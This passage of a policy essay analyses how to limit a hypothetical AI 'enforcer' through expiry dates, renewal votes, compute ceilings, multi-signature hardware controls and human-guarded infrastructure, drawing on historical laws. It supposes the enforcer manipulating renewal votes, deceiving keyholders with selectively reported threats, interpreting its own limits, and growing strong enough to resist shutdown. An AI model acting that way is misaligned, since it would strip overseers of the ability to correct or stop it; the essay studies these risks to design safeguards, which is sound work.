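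The American founders took up the idea by limiting army funding to two years at a time. In Federalist 26, an essay defending the new constitution, Alexander Hamilton argued that each vote would force legislators to justify the army in public and give the opposition a chance to raise the alarm. He also thought an army large enough to threaten liberty would take years to build, so conspirators would need to win several votes in a row. Gersen finds this plausible but points out that legislators might examine a temporary measure less carefully than a permanent one.

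An AI enforcer could become dangerous much faster than an eighteenth-century army. If its software efficiency doubled every eight months, its effective compute would grow eightfold between votes two years apart. If efficiency grew tenfold a year, effective compute would grow a hundredfold over the same period.

Neither army disappeared during a lapse. England had no Mutiny Act for almost four years from 1698 but kept a smaller army. In 1877 the American Congress adjourned without funding the army, because the House wanted to restrict the use of troops in the South. Soldiers went unpaid for several months, but they kept their weapons and commanders, and in that time they fought a war against the Nez Perce and helped to suppress a national railway strike.

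An enforcer that lost its legal authority would still have its chips. If those chips ran only under licence, the founders could make them stop working by the expiry date by letting no licence last beyond it. This would work only if whoever held the key for signing licences then refused to issue another.

### The Patriot Act

Congress passed the Patriot Act six weeks after the September 2001 attacks. About half of its surveillance powers were due to expire at the end of 2005. After a short extension, Congress made 14 of the 16 expiring sections permanent in March 2006, so they no longer needed a vote to continue. To prevent this, an enforcer's founding law would have to require every renewal to set a new expiry date.

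Congress renewed Section 215, which let investigators demand business records, several more times. Few people outside the government knew in 2011 that the National Security Agency was using it to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. Edward Snowden, a contractor for the agency, revealed this in 2013. When the section came up for renewal in 2015, Congress let it lapse for about two days, then restored it with a law that ended the bulk collection. The House passed that law by 338 to 88 and the Senate by 67 to 32.

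The expiry date gave reformers their opportunity in 2015, but they also needed the leak. A review of an AI enforcer could easily resemble the one in 2011, since few people would know how the enforcer was using its powers.

Section 215 and two related powers lapsed again on 15 March 2020. In May the Senate voted 80 to 16 for an amended renewal, but President Trump threatened to veto it and the House did not pass it. The government could still use the powers in investigations that had begun before the lapse.

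### Section 702

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets American agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad without a warrant. This also captures messages that Americans send to them. Congress passed it in 2008 and renewed it in 2012, 2018 and 2024, the last time for only two years, until 20 April 2026.

Early on 17 April, House leaders proposed a five-year renewal and then an 18-month one. About 20 Republicans joined most Democrats in blocking both. Shortly after 2 a.m. the House agreed to extend the law to 30 April, and the Senate followed later that day, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Senate extends surveillance powers until April 30* (2026). Neither chamber took a recorded vote on the extension.

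On 29 April the House voted 235 to 191 to renew Section 702 until 2029. Banner and Backbone's *Banner Brief* (2026) says the House put the renewal in an unrelated Senate bill that would also ban the central bank from issuing a digital currency. Congress moved the deadline again, to 12 June. On 5 June the Senate voted 47 to 52 against taking up the House's bill, with seven Republicans joining the Democrats, according to CBS News' *Senate fails to extend FISA surveillance program as deadline nears* (2026). The House then rejected a final short extension, 198 to 218.

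The law expired on 12 June, but the surveillance continued. A special court approves the programme's rules for a year at a time, most recently on 17 March 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* explains that existing orders remain valid until they expire, so agencies can continue until 17 March 2027. Yahoo challenged such an arrangement in 2008 by refusing to obey an order after an earlier law lapsed. According to the Brennan Center (2026), the court ruled against the company and Congress later strengthened the provision.

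In November the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, testified that the lapse had not substantially reduced the number of communications collected. He still wanted a prompt renewal, because internet companies might otherwise refuse to cooperate. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) describes the law as still lapsed in early December.

Some of the pressure to renew a temporary law comes from people who depend on it. According to Michigan Public (2026), the government says that more than 60 per cent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on information collected under Section 702. The Joint Chiefs of Staff warned that losing Section 702 would significantly impair American security, in a statement quoted in the Senate Republican Leader's *Senate Democrats Must Not Let FISA Section 702 Lapse* (2026). More generally, Underhill and Ayres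 think people who come to rely on a temporary law are likely to join the effort to renew it. Governments would depend even more on an AI enforcer if they had dismantled their own defences after creating it.

Supporters can also put the burden back on opponents by attaching the renewal to a bill that has to pass. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) describes a push by senior Democrats to renew Section 702 before newly elected members arrive in January. One of them, Senator Mark Warner, said the only way to do this was to attach the renewal to something larger. The annual defence bill was an obvious candidate. If the renewal were attached to it, a legislator who wanted to stop warrantless searches would have to vote against the whole defence bill. More than two dozen advocacy groups objected to the push in a letter reported in Common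 Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public, Coalition Says Don't Renew*.

An enforcer's founding law could require a separate recorded vote on each renewal and forbid very short extensions. This would at least prevent governments from renewing the enforcer at the last minute because they hadn't agreed on an alternative.

### When the renewers are the users, or the targets

Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, the president can renew a power without anyone else's consent. A national emergency ends after a year unless the president gives notice that it will continue. The Act also requires each house of Congress to meet every six months to consider a vote on ending the emergency, but neither house held such a vote until 2019.

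Originally, Congress could end an emergency without the president's signature. After the Supreme Court ruled out that kind of procedure in 1983, Congress replaced it with one that the president can veto. In 2019 the House voted 245 to 182, and the Senate 59 to 41, to end President Trump's emergency at the Mexican border. He vetoed the resolution, and the House's 248 votes to override the veto fell short of two-thirds. For more than 45 years, presidents have renewed the emergency declared over Iran in November 1979.

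The independent counsel law had a very different history. Congress passed it in 1978, after Watergate, so that prosecutors from outside the normal chain of command could investigate senior officials. The law had a five-year term, and Congress renewed it in 1983 and 1987. It lapsed in December 1992, after Republicans angry about the Iran-Contra investigation opposed renewing it. Congress revived it in 1994. By 1999, Kenneth Starr's investigation of President Clinton had turned many Democrats against it too, and Congress let it expire for good.

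Investigations that had already begun could continue after the law expired. The investigation of former housing secretary Henry Cisneros did not produce its final report until 2006, more than six years after the expiry.

A law that authorizes an AI enforcer until a set date might be renewed or might lapse. Governments that felt safer with the enforcer would want to keep it, as presidents want to keep emergency powers. But the enforcer would also police those governments, so one that was planning an invasion would dislike it, much as politicians came to dislike the independent counsel. The law could therefore lapse because the enforcer was doing its job well.

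Starting in 1976, about half of American states passed general sunset laws, which set many agencies to close unless the legislature reviewed and renewed them. Since 1977, Texas has abolished about 40 agencies and merged or transferred roughly 50 more. But the legal scholar Guido Calabresi, whom Gersen cites, suspected that sunset laws had removed only trivial regulations that legislators would have repealed anyway. Reviews also took a lot of work, and general sunset laws soon fell out of favour.

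Gersen concludes from a wide range of American laws that neither automatic renewal nor automatic expiry is the norm. On this evidence, expiry dates are better than ceilings at forcing a decision but no more reliable at producing a smaller institution.

### An interim arrangement for AGI

In *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, MacAskill and Hadshar (2026) consider an institution that would resemble an AI enforcer. They think the first project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI roughly as capable as people in all areas, might quickly develop superintelligence and become a de facto world government. It could disarm other countries without bloodshed and prevent anyone else from building a superintelligence.

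If that is a serious possibility, MacAskill and Hadshar argue, an explicitly interim arrangement becomes more attractive. The countries in charge would make a binding agreement to renegotiate the project's government after a set number of years. Designing a good world government is very difficult, and people would do it better after more thought and with help from advanced AI. The two hold this view weakly and don't claim that an interim arrangement would be best all things considered.

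Their precedent is Intelsat, an international organisation founded in 1964 to run communications satellites. The United States initially had about 61 per cent of the votes on its governing committee. The interim agreement called for permanent arrangements by the start of 1970. Negotiations took longer, but the United States accepted a permanent agreement that came into force in 1973 and capped any member's share of the vote at 40 per cent.

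However, Intelsat's interim agreement stayed in force after 1970, until the permanent one replaced it, so Intelsat had a deadline for negotiations rather than an expiry date. Under a similar arrangement, a country that benefited from an AI enforcer's interim rules could keep them in force by prolonging the talks. The founders would have to specify what happens if the talks fail, and choose an outcome that wouldn't tempt any country to stall.

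The suggestion that advanced AI could help with the permanent design is further complicated if the most capable adviser available is the enforcer itself, because it would then be advising governments on whether to keep it.

### When a short hold on power becomes a long one

William MacAskill explains in *Bootstrapping to viatopia* (October 2025) how temporary power can become permanent. He imagines leaders of a world government who can secure their position for 10 years. They use those years to secure another 20, and those 20 to secure another 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". The leaders don't need a plan for permanent rule if each period is long enough for them to secure a longer one.

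An enforcer could do something similar through regular renewals. Suppose governments review it every five years, and the first review has a 50 per cent chance of ending it. If that chance stays the same, the enforcer will almost certainly end eventually. But it might never end if each renewal makes governments more dependent on it and halves the chance that the next review will end it.

| Reviews held | Chance it survives if the risk stays at 50% | Chance it survives if the risk halves each time |
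|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 38% |
| 4 | 6% | 31% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 29% |

In the last column, the enforcer's chance of surviving never falls below about 29 per cent, however many reviews there are. An enforcer that passes its first four reviews has about a 6 per cent chance of ever losing one. The early reviews, held while governments still had their own armies, inspectors and experts, would therefore matter most.

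The enforcer could improve its chances of renewal without lying. It could time a report of a real threat to arrive just before a vote, help undecided governments with their local problems, or take over so many tasks that nobody else remembered how to do them. A dishonest enforcer could also exaggerate threats or discredit its opponents. The founders could set the deadline for a review's evidence several months before the vote. That would make a last-minute alarm less useful, but it would also delay the response to a genuine one.

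MacAskill sees a hopeful version of the same process, in which a one-month pause in AI development might give leaders time to realise they need another month, and then several more. They could decide how long to wait with better information than they have today. Short, renewable terms could likewise let an enforcer's overseers make later decisions with better information.

One reader objected in the comments that a series of ever longer arrangements could itself lead gradually to lock-in. A simple safeguard would be to forbid any renewal longer than the original term. The objection also supports a first term far shorter than the 200 years Goertzel would give his AI Nanny.

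### The cost of a known date

With any expiry date, adversaries know when protection may end. A government planning an invasion could spend the enforcer's term preparing in secret and then wait for a failed vote. Someone with a hidden data centre would need much less time. At the 20 per cent utilisation used earlier, 100,000 Rubin chips could complete about 60 training runs of 10²⁴ FLOP during a two-day lapse like the one in 2015.

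More frequent votes make such a lapse more likely. If each renewal has a 5 per cent chance of failing by accident, yearly votes over 20 years carry a 64 per cent chance of at least one lapse, compared with about 19 per cent for votes every five years. But a five-year term could leave a faulty enforcer in place for almost five years after people noticed the fault, unless they had another way to stop it.

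A renewal can fail for reasons that have little to do with the power being renewed. In June 2026 Democrats refused to extend Section 702 until President Trump withdrew his choice of acting intelligence director, Bill Pulte, according to LEX 18's *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire*. If renewing an enforcer required unanimous consent, each government could demand a trade concession in return for its vote. James Madison had a similar worry about Thomas Jefferson's suggestion that every constitution should expire after 19 years. He expected lobbying and factional conflict to make each transition unstable.

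Some of an enforcer's effects might outlast its authority. *After the sunset* finds that a temporary law can keep changing people's behaviour after it ends. For example, a country that had destroyed its illegal chips would need time to replace them. But someone who had complied only because the enforcer was watching could resume the banned activity at once.

The founders could add a winding-down period, like the nine months of continued collection under Section 702. During this period, the enforcer would keep its existing duties but could not add chips, sensors or new tasks, and governments would have time to agree on a renewal or restore their own defences. This would make a lapse less dangerous but probably more likely, since legislators find it easier to miss a deadline when there are no immediate consequences.

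Governments could also give each duty its own expiry date, so that the authority to search for engineered viruses ended in a different year from the authority to inspect data centres. An adversary would then never find the whole enforcer switched off at once. But governments would have to hold more votes, which would give them more opportunities to trade their votes for something else.

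## Who could raise the ceiling?

An enforcer would spend most of its years between renewal votes, when its ceiling would be only as firm as the procedure for changing it. A loose procedure could let the enforcer grow for no good reason, while a strict one could hold it at 100,000 chips when it needed 150,000 to stop a rival. Whoever can raise the ceiling has to judge whether the enforcer needs a higher one, often using evidence from the enforcer itself.

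### Why founders bind their successors

*Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), by the political theorist Jon Elster, is the best-known account of why people limit their own future choices. Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens without steering onto the rocks, so he plugs his crew's ears with wax, has them tie him to the mast, and tells them to tighten the ropes if he begs for release. A country that requires a two-thirds majority to change its constitution may be doing something similar, because its people expect to be frightened or angry one day and don't trust what they would decide then.

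Elster partly withdrew the comparison in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000). He argued that constitution-makers mostly bind other people, such as later majorities. He also observed that countries tend to write constitutions during crises, when passions run high. An enforcer's founders would bind future governments, and would probably write in fear of a war or a rival superintelligence. They might set the ceiling too high, and a procedure that made every change difficult would preserve the mistake.

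Legal procedure is only part of what keeps a rule in place. In *Political Entrenchment and Public Law* (2015), the legal scholars Daryl Levinson and Benjamin Sachs compare formal entrenchment, which makes a rule hard to change on paper, with functional entrenchment, which changes the politics around it. For example, a government can protect a policy by strengthening the groups that benefit from it. An enforcer's beneficiaries would include the chip makers who sell to it and governments that have given up their armies, and both would favour a larger enforcer. The founders could counter that pressure with physical limits. If the data centres' only power line carried 250 megawatts, about what 100,000 Rubin chips need, a vote to double the number of chips would have little effect until somebody built another line.

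Rules can also change while their wording stays the same. David Strauss argued in *The Irrelevance of Constitutional Amendments* (2001) that formal amendments have mattered surprisingly little in American history. In 1924, for example, Congress proposed an amendment to allow national laws against child labour. Too few states ratified it, but the Supreme Court upheld such a law in 1941.

Changing the unit of measurement could effectively raise an enforcer's ceiling. Suppose the law allows 100,000 H100-equivalents. A Rubin chip's rating depends on the number format, so that limit permits either 11,300 Rubins or 24,700. An official who chose the format could more than double the fleet without changing the legal limit. Under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, the head of the technical body proposes changes to technical definitions. For an enforcer, these definitions should be as hard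 to change as the limit itself.

### The enforcer and the states that founded it

An enforcer that can raise its own limit has no hard ceiling. It has the best information about its workload, but it also has the same reasons to seek more resources as any ambitious bureau. Even if others set the ceiling, the enforcer could regain some control by interpreting the rules. *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* suggests that a panel of people, AIs or people with AI help could settle ambiguities, much as courts do. Alternatively, the enforcer could simulate a panel and follow the agreement it would reach. But if the question were whether rented chips count towards the ceiling, a simulated panel would leave the answer to the enforcer.

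The founding states have a better claim to decide, since they would supply the chips and live with the result. But they would be tempted to raise the ceiling whenever they feared an outsider, or when the enforcer was mainly watching other people. Rivalry between them could also block an increase that all of them needed. In December 2010 the IMF's members agreed to double its permanent funds, but the change couldn't take effect until members holding 85 per cent of the votes accepted it. The United States held about 17 per cent, enough to block it, and Congress didn't approve it until December 2015.

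The night-watchman essay would require a consensus of the major powers to amend the enforcer's duties, but it would not name those powers in advance. The United States and China might no longer be important in 10 or 100 years, and naming them could keep them in control long after they had lost their importance. The essay compares this with an old treaty that still gave great power to the Vatican. But somebody would have to decide which countries count as major powers, and if the enforcer decided, it would be choosing its own overseers. The founders could instead fix the list for ten years at a time and update it from figures on population and output that the enforcer neither collects nor checks.

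A founding state might also try to enlarge the enforcer secretly. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) contains a simple model of when a state would break an agreement on AI chips. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to the state and winning an AI race is worth *U*, while losing or a catastrophe is worth nothing. If *p* is the chance of catastrophe and *w* the chance of winning after breaking the agreement first, breaking it pays when

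*U* × (1 − *p*) × *w* > 1.

With *U* at 1.5 and *p* at 10 per cent, the state would have to be at least 74 per cent sure of winning to gain from breaking the agreement. Quick detection keeps *w* close to one half, because the other side can respond. But if the enforcer were willing to take sides, and secretly giving it more chips made victory 95 per cent likely, breaking the agreement would be worth about 1.28. Every founding state therefore needs its own way of counting the chips, even if it trusts the others.

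### Legislatures, voters and courts

A legislature would debate an increase in public, but its members would hear from suppliers who want the orders and districts that want the data centres. They would also be under great pressure to act after an attack. In calmer times they might fail to pass a justified increase. There is no world legislature, so an international ceiling would depend on many national legislatures. In 2005 the parties to a treaty on protecting nuclear material agreed to strengthen it, but the amendment needed ratification by two-thirds of them and did not take effect until 2016.

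A referendum would be harder for suppliers to capture than a committee, but voters couldn't examine secret evidence, and a vote soon after an attack would mostly reflect fear. At other times, referendums can block most changes. Amending Australia's constitution takes a national majority and majorities in at least four of the six states, and voters have approved only eight of 45 proposals. A similar rule for the ceiling would stop many increases, both good and bad.

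Judges with secure jobs have less to gain from a larger enforcer. Their weakness is that they defer to officials who say security is at stake. In 1944 the US Supreme Court upheld the removal of Japanese Americans from the West Coast, relying on the army's claim that it was necessary. The government's lawyers did not tell the court about a naval intelligence report that undermined the claim, as the Justice Department admitted in 2011.

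Courts might also refuse an increase that circumstances had made necessary. International law sometimes lets a state leave a treaty after a fundamental change of circumstances. A state might invoke this rule after a surge in rivals' computing power, but the International Court of Justice applies it narrowly. In 1997 the court rejected Hungary's attempt to use the rule to escape a 1977 agreement to build dams on the Danube. Courts also have to wait for somebody to bring a case. They are better suited to checking that others followed the procedure than to deciding how many chips to allow.

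### Technical agencies

The European Union's AI Act gives the European Commission, the EU's executive, direct power over a compute threshold. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has capabilities that create "systemic risk", which brings extra duties for its maker. According to the Commission's *Article 51*, the Commission must amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. It does so through a delegated act, a measure that it adopts itself under authority from the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments.

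The European Commission's *Article 97* sets out the checks on this power. The Commission must consult experts from every member state and notify Parliament and the Council of any change. The change takes effect unless one of them objects within three months, or six if either asks for more time. Parliament can object only by a majority of all its members, so an absence has the same effect as a vote against objecting. The Commission holds the power for five years from August 2024, and the term renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council opposes the renewal. Either can also revoke the power at any time, but any change already in force stays in force.

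This procedure relies on legislators to notice a mistake and organise against it. For an enforcer's ceiling, the founders should reverse the default, so that an increase fails unless legislators vote for it.

But the Commission has been slow to use its power. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that in July 2025 France and Germany were pushing for a higher threshold to ease the burden on local companies. Experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision, along with a way for companies to rebut the presumption. By April 2026 tens of models seemed likely to pass the threshold within months, but the Commission still hadn't committed to an update, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*. When the Commission's AI Office began enforcing the rules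 on 2 August (Help Net Security, 2026, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*), the threshold was still 10²⁵.

The body that enforces the threshold can also change it, and it left the number alone for its first two years with that power, despite rapid progress in AI. This is only mildly reassuring, because raising the threshold would leave the AI Office with fewer models to supervise, whereas raising the ceiling would give an enforcer's agency a larger system to run. The delay also shows that an easy procedure doesn't guarantee a timely change.

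Scher and colleagues would let an agency act much faster. The director-general of their technical body could change the FLOP thresholds immediately if inaction posed a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it, and each council member, initially only the United States and China, would have a veto. A related draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, has the same emergency power but makes approval easier. Its council has 15 members, and if they can't reach consensus within 24 hours, a majority of those present and voting decides. Ten members make a quorum, so six votes could be enough to approve a change.

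Both drafts aim to restrict AI developers, who would lose little if an unnecessary restriction lasted a month. But raising an enforcer's ceiling for a month could do lasting damage. An extra 100,000 Rubin chips at 20 per cent utilisation would perform about 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 30 days, enough for 900 training runs at the drafts' limit of 10²⁴. People could then switch the chips off, but the enforcer might keep the models it had trained. An agency with emergency powers should therefore be able to lower the ceiling but not raise it.

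### How many keys?

The founders could divide the power to raise the ceiling among several keyholders, people or bodies whose consent the law requires for a change. The FlexHEG design, which puts a guarantee processor beside each AI chip, could enforce this in hardware. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a chip that accepts new rules only if enough approvers on a list have signed them, and different kinds of change can require different approvers.

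The designers' basic version requires a signature from every approver, probably a small group of major states. They also consider a vote that passes with a set number of members, but expect major states to insist on a veto, because a majority might write rules that slow the chips a particular country uses. Smaller states could share one key as a bloc.

Raising an enforcer's ceiling removes a restriction, so a veto favours the most cautious keyholder. A veto over rules for ordinary AI chips favours whichever state is least worried about AI, because a new rule there usually adds a restriction.

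Suppose five keyholders judge independently, and each has a 20 per cent chance of approving a bad request and a 90 per cent chance of approving a justified one. The chance that exactly three approve a bad request is 10 × 0.2³ × 0.8², or 5.1 per cent, since there are ten ways to choose three keyholders from five. Adding the chances for four and five gives a 5.8 per cent chance that at least three approve it.

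| Signatures needed | Approves one bad request | Approves at least one of 20 bad requests | Approves a justified request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three of five | 5.8% | 70% | 99% |
| Four of five | 0.7% | 13% | 92% |
| Five of five | 0.03% | 0.6% | 59% |

Requiring four signatures instead of three blocks few additional justified requests, but requiring five blocks another third of them to stop a further 0.64 per cent of bad ones. That is worthwhile only if bad requests do about 50 times as much expected harm as missed increases, allowing for how often each kind arises. Some founders would accept that trade-off if one bad increase could be irreversible. The law should also limit how often anyone may ask, because the table shows that a keyholder group that looks safe for one request looks much worse after 20.

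The keyholders must not be able to weaken the voting rule that binds them. In the FlexHEG design, an update can change the conditions for accepting later updates. If raising the ceiling took five signatures but changing the voting rule took only three, three keyholders could lower the first requirement to three and then raise the ceiling. The original plan for FlexHEG, by the researcher David Dalrymple, included rules that restrict future rules, but *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) concludes that key parts of his plan are probably infeasible in early versions. It is hard to write code that recognises an abusive rule but much easier to write code that recognises a larger number, so restricting future rules may be more practical for a ceiling than for AI in general.

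Deadlock is another danger. FlexHEG rules would expire after perhaps three months so that every chip stays up to date, and a chip without valid rules would lock down. One approver could then threaten to disable everybody's chips by refusing to sign. The design would let a majority extend the current rules, but after everyone had agreed on stricter rules, a few approvers could secretly extend the old ones and keep using them in their own data centres. With an enforcer, a friendly majority could do this after a vote to lower the ceiling. A signing device that numbers every signature, so that it can't produce two conflicting ones, might prevent this.

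### When one adviser briefs every keyholder

The figures so far hold only if the keyholders make mistakes independently. If the enforcer briefs all five, one false report can mislead them all. Suppose 10 per cent of bad requests come with a deception that makes them look exactly like justified ones, and each keyholder approves such a request with 90 per cent probability. The chance of approving a bad request then rises from 5.8 to 15 per cent if three signatures are required, and from 0.7 to 9.8 per cent if four are. If all five are required, it rises from 0.03 to 5.9 per cent, almost 200 times as high.

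Requiring more signatures can't stop a perfectly faked request. A fully deceived keyholder behaves just like one facing a real threat, so any voting rule that approves 99 per cent of justified requests will also approve 99 per cent of perfect fakes.

This happened to the American Congress in August 1964, when the government reported that North Vietnamese boats had attacked American ships twice in the Gulf of Tonkin. The House voted 416 to 0, and the Senate 88 to 2, to let President Johnson use force. The second attack had not taken place, and a historian at the National Security Agency later concluded that its staff had skewed the intelligence to suggest that it had. Nearly all of the more than 500 legislators who voted depended on one account of what had happened at sea.

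An enforcer's control of information about threats would matter even more than its skill at arguing. Keyholders can judge for themselves whether an increase costs too much, but not whether a hidden laboratory exists if only the enforcer has looked. The enforcer could mislead them without inventing anything. If 2 per cent of harmless laboratories look suspicious, an enforcer that watches 10,000 of them would have 200 alarming cases to choose from.

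AI systems are also good at arguing. *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger et al., 2025) tested how well people and the AI model Claude 3.5 Sonnet could steer quiz takers towards particular answers. The human persuaders and the quiz takers could both earn money by doing well. The model was more persuasive than the people, including when it argued for wrong answers.

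In a much larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models on almost 77,000 people and 707 political issues. Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and tailoring arguments to the individual mattered less. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

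The participants were members of the public, whereas keyholders would have expert staff and a duty to be suspicious. But the keyholders would also face a system far more capable than any of these models, and it could spend years learning what convinces each of them.

### Keeping the keyholders' judgement separate

The most direct remedy is a source of evidence that the enforcer doesn't control. Suppose two of the five keyholders rely on their own intelligence services, so the enforcer's deception never reaches them. Suppose also that the law requires four signatures, including both of theirs. With the same 10 per cent chance of deception, the keyholders would approve about 0.8 per cent of bad requests, compared with 9.8 per cent under the plain four-of-five rule. They would still approve 79 per cent of justified requests, assuming the other services recognise real threats equally well.

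That assumption is doubtful, because the enforcer prevents anyone from building its equal, so the services would have to use weaker AI. The enforcer might also audit the AI tools they rely on. But checking a claim is often easier than discovering it. If the enforcer reports an illegal data centre at a particular address, inspectors can go there and count the chips. The law could require every request to rest mainly on claims that outsiders can check in this way. However, if the enforcer had detected a real rival but couldn't locate it, this rule would delay a justified increase when delay is most dangerous.

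Delay can help expose a deception. If outsiders have a 20 per cent chance each month of discovering a false report, it has about a 51 per cent chance of going undetected for three months and a 26 per cent chance of going undetected for six. But time alone may not change minds. *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs Through Dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) found that conversations with an AI model reduced belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20 per cent on average, with no sign of fading after two months. The model was arguing for the truth, but a lasting effect would be just as useful to a system arguing for something false. A waiting period therefore needs somebody whose job is to look for contrary evidence.

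The founders could also forbid the enforcer from asking for an increase, so that only keyholders could propose one. This would end direct lobbying, but the enforcer could still shape the debate by choosing what to report, or persuade a government to make the request. The ban would also prevent an honest enforcer from warning that it was too weak. A compromise would let it publish a fixed set of figures every quarter, such as inspections completed and cases waiting, without recommending a response. Keyholders could receive everything else in writing through their own staff and never speak with the enforcer.

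### Who guards the hardware?

All these procedures work only if a vote determines how many chips the enforcer uses. If the enforcer's robots maintain its data centres and guard the doors, the enforcer would control its own ceiling and could ignore the vote.

Cryptographic signatures solve only part of this problem, because an enforcer that can't forge a keyholder's signature may still find a way to make the chips run without one. FlexHEG's designers don't fully trust protection against tampering and expect inspections to continue. They especially fear that a state might find a flaw affecting huge numbers of chips, then withhold its signature from the update that would fix it, letting it escape rules that still bound everyone else.

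An enforcer may be more likely than any state to find such a flaw, and a single keyholder friendly to it could then block the repair. Security repairs should therefore need fewer signatures than raising the ceiling, if outside engineers confirm that the repairs leave the ceiling unchanged.

The enforcer must also be unable to obtain chips that lack these controls. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* points out that no country currently makes advanced chips entirely by itself, and suggests that states could deliberately spread the supply chain so that no bloc could either. An enforcer should also have no chip factory of its own. If its job included protecting factories from sabotage, people would still need to control what left the factories.

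The night-watchman essay would forbid shutting down the enforcer outside the agreed procedures. That rule would protect the enforcer from a coup, but somebody would have to decide whether a vote to remove half its chips was valid. If the enforcer decides, it can reject an inconvenient result by finding that a keyholder acted under duress. A court could certify the vote instead, and human crews at the power line and the licence server could carry it out.

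Once the enforcer is strong enough to overpower those crews, the ceiling is no longer a structural check. A reliable enforcer would still obey it, but people could no longer force an unreliable one to. A vote that takes the enforcer past that point may be the last one people can reverse, so it deserves the strictest rule. If engineers thought people could still shut down an enforcer with 150,000 chips but were unsure about 200,000, the law could require four signatures for any increase up to 150,000 and all five for anything higher.

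## Could a stronger adversary justify raising it?

The best reason to raise an enforcer's ceiling is that the enforcer would otherwise lose to a stronger adversary. A limit of 100,000 chips protects people from the enforcer, but it does little for them if a rival with 300,000 chips destroys the enforcer.

Omohundro (2013), in *Some simple systems would be very harmful*, argued that a safe system needs more resources than a harmful one to match it. A harmful system can act more aggressively and use its resources more efficiently, because it doesn't have to obey limits that guarantee safety. If an enforcer spent half its compute checking that its actions were within its remit and wouldn't injure bystanders, it would need 200,000 chips to match a rival with 100,000. Omohundro also thought that anyone with the design of a powerful system could easily make it harmful with a simple change to its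 goals.

Matching an adversary's resources might not be enough to stop it. Omohundro expected an attacker to win if it had enough resources to send a superior force against each small part of the defender. With a smaller advantage, the attacker might fight for a long time without winning. He didn't know how large the advantage had to be, and thought people would need to find out before they could be confident of stopping a harmful system. Rivals would be more likely to negotiate if an enforcer clearly had enough resources to win. He compared harmful systems to forest fires, which are fairly easy to stop early but extremely hard to contain once they have grown.

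Conflict also changes where a system should keep its hardware. Omohundro expected an efficient system to pack its hardware tightly together, but one at war to spread it out. Keeping all of an enforcer's chips in three known buildings helps inspectors, but it means an enemy has only three targets to hit. Doubling the number of chips in those buildings would not change the number of targets.

### A model of the contest

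Economists describe conflicts with a contest success function, a formula that converts each side's resources into its chance of winning. In a common version, an enforcer with resources *E* facing an adversary with resources *A* prevails with probability

*E*ᵐ/(*E*ᵐ + *A*ᵐ).

The exponent *m* sets how much resources matter. If it is zero, each side has an even chance of winning regardless of resources, and if it is very large, the side with more resources almost always wins. The table holds the enforcer's resources at 100 while a rival's start at 10 and double every year.

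| Year | Rival's resources | Enforcer's chance, *m* = 0.5 | *m* = 1 | *m* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 76% | 91% | 99% |
| 1 | 20 | 69% | 83% | 96% |
| 2 | 40 | 61% | 71% | 86% |
| 3 | 80 | 53% | 56% | 61% |
| 4 | 160 | 44% | 38% | 28% |

The rival overtakes the enforcer after about three years and four months, whatever the value of *m*. A higher *m* makes the fixed ceiling look safe for longer and then fail faster. With *m* at 2, the enforcer has an 86 per cent chance in the second year but only 28 per cent in the fourth. Governments that waited for clear signs of trouble would have little time to agree on an increase.

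A single increase doesn't help for long either. If *m* is 1 and governments double the enforcer's resources in year 4, its chance rises from 38 to 56 per cent, its level a year earlier. Keeping the chance at 91 per cent would take ten times the rival's resources, or 1,600 by year 4. If *m* is 2, it would take about 510. The ceiling would have to keep rising with the rival's resources, much like a share ceiling. Better software could provide some of this growth without new chips.

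The answer also depends on whether defending takes fewer resources than attacking. Under an old military rule of thumb, attackers need three times the defenders' strength where they try to break through. Suppose, then, that each unit of the enforcer's resources counts for three of the rival's when the enforcer is defending. With *m* at 1, its chance in year 4 is 65 per cent instead of 38. If the enforcer attacks and the rival has this advantage instead, the enforcer's chance is 17 per cent. An enforcer would probably have to do both, since it might guard a city against drones one week and raid a hidden data centre the next. Even on defence, a threefold advantage only postpones the decline by about 19 months, because the rival's resources keep doubling.

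### When both sides grow

This formula depends only on the ratio between the two sides, so doubling both changes nothing. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) shows that real conflicts may not work like this. In its models of invasions and cyberattacks, growth on both sides favours the attacker at first and the defender later.

Their simpler model is of cyberattacks on a program with 100 hidden flaws. The attacker and the defender search it separately, and the defender repairs whatever it finds, so the attacker can use only the flaws that it finds and the defender misses. Even when both sides find the same number of flaws, the number the attacker can expect to use depends on how many they find. It is nine if each side finds 10 at random, 25 if each finds 50, nine again if each finds 90, and zero if each finds all 100.

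The attacker does well at first by exploiting gaps in the defence, but those gaps disappear once the defender can cover everything. This supports raising an enforcer's ceiling when the increase would let it finish covering a finite set of sites. An enforcer able to watch 5,000 of the world's 10,000 registered laboratories would gain a lot from being able to watch the other 5,000, but much less from capacity for another 10,000 after that. No increase would let it finish covering an unlimited number of rented rooms.

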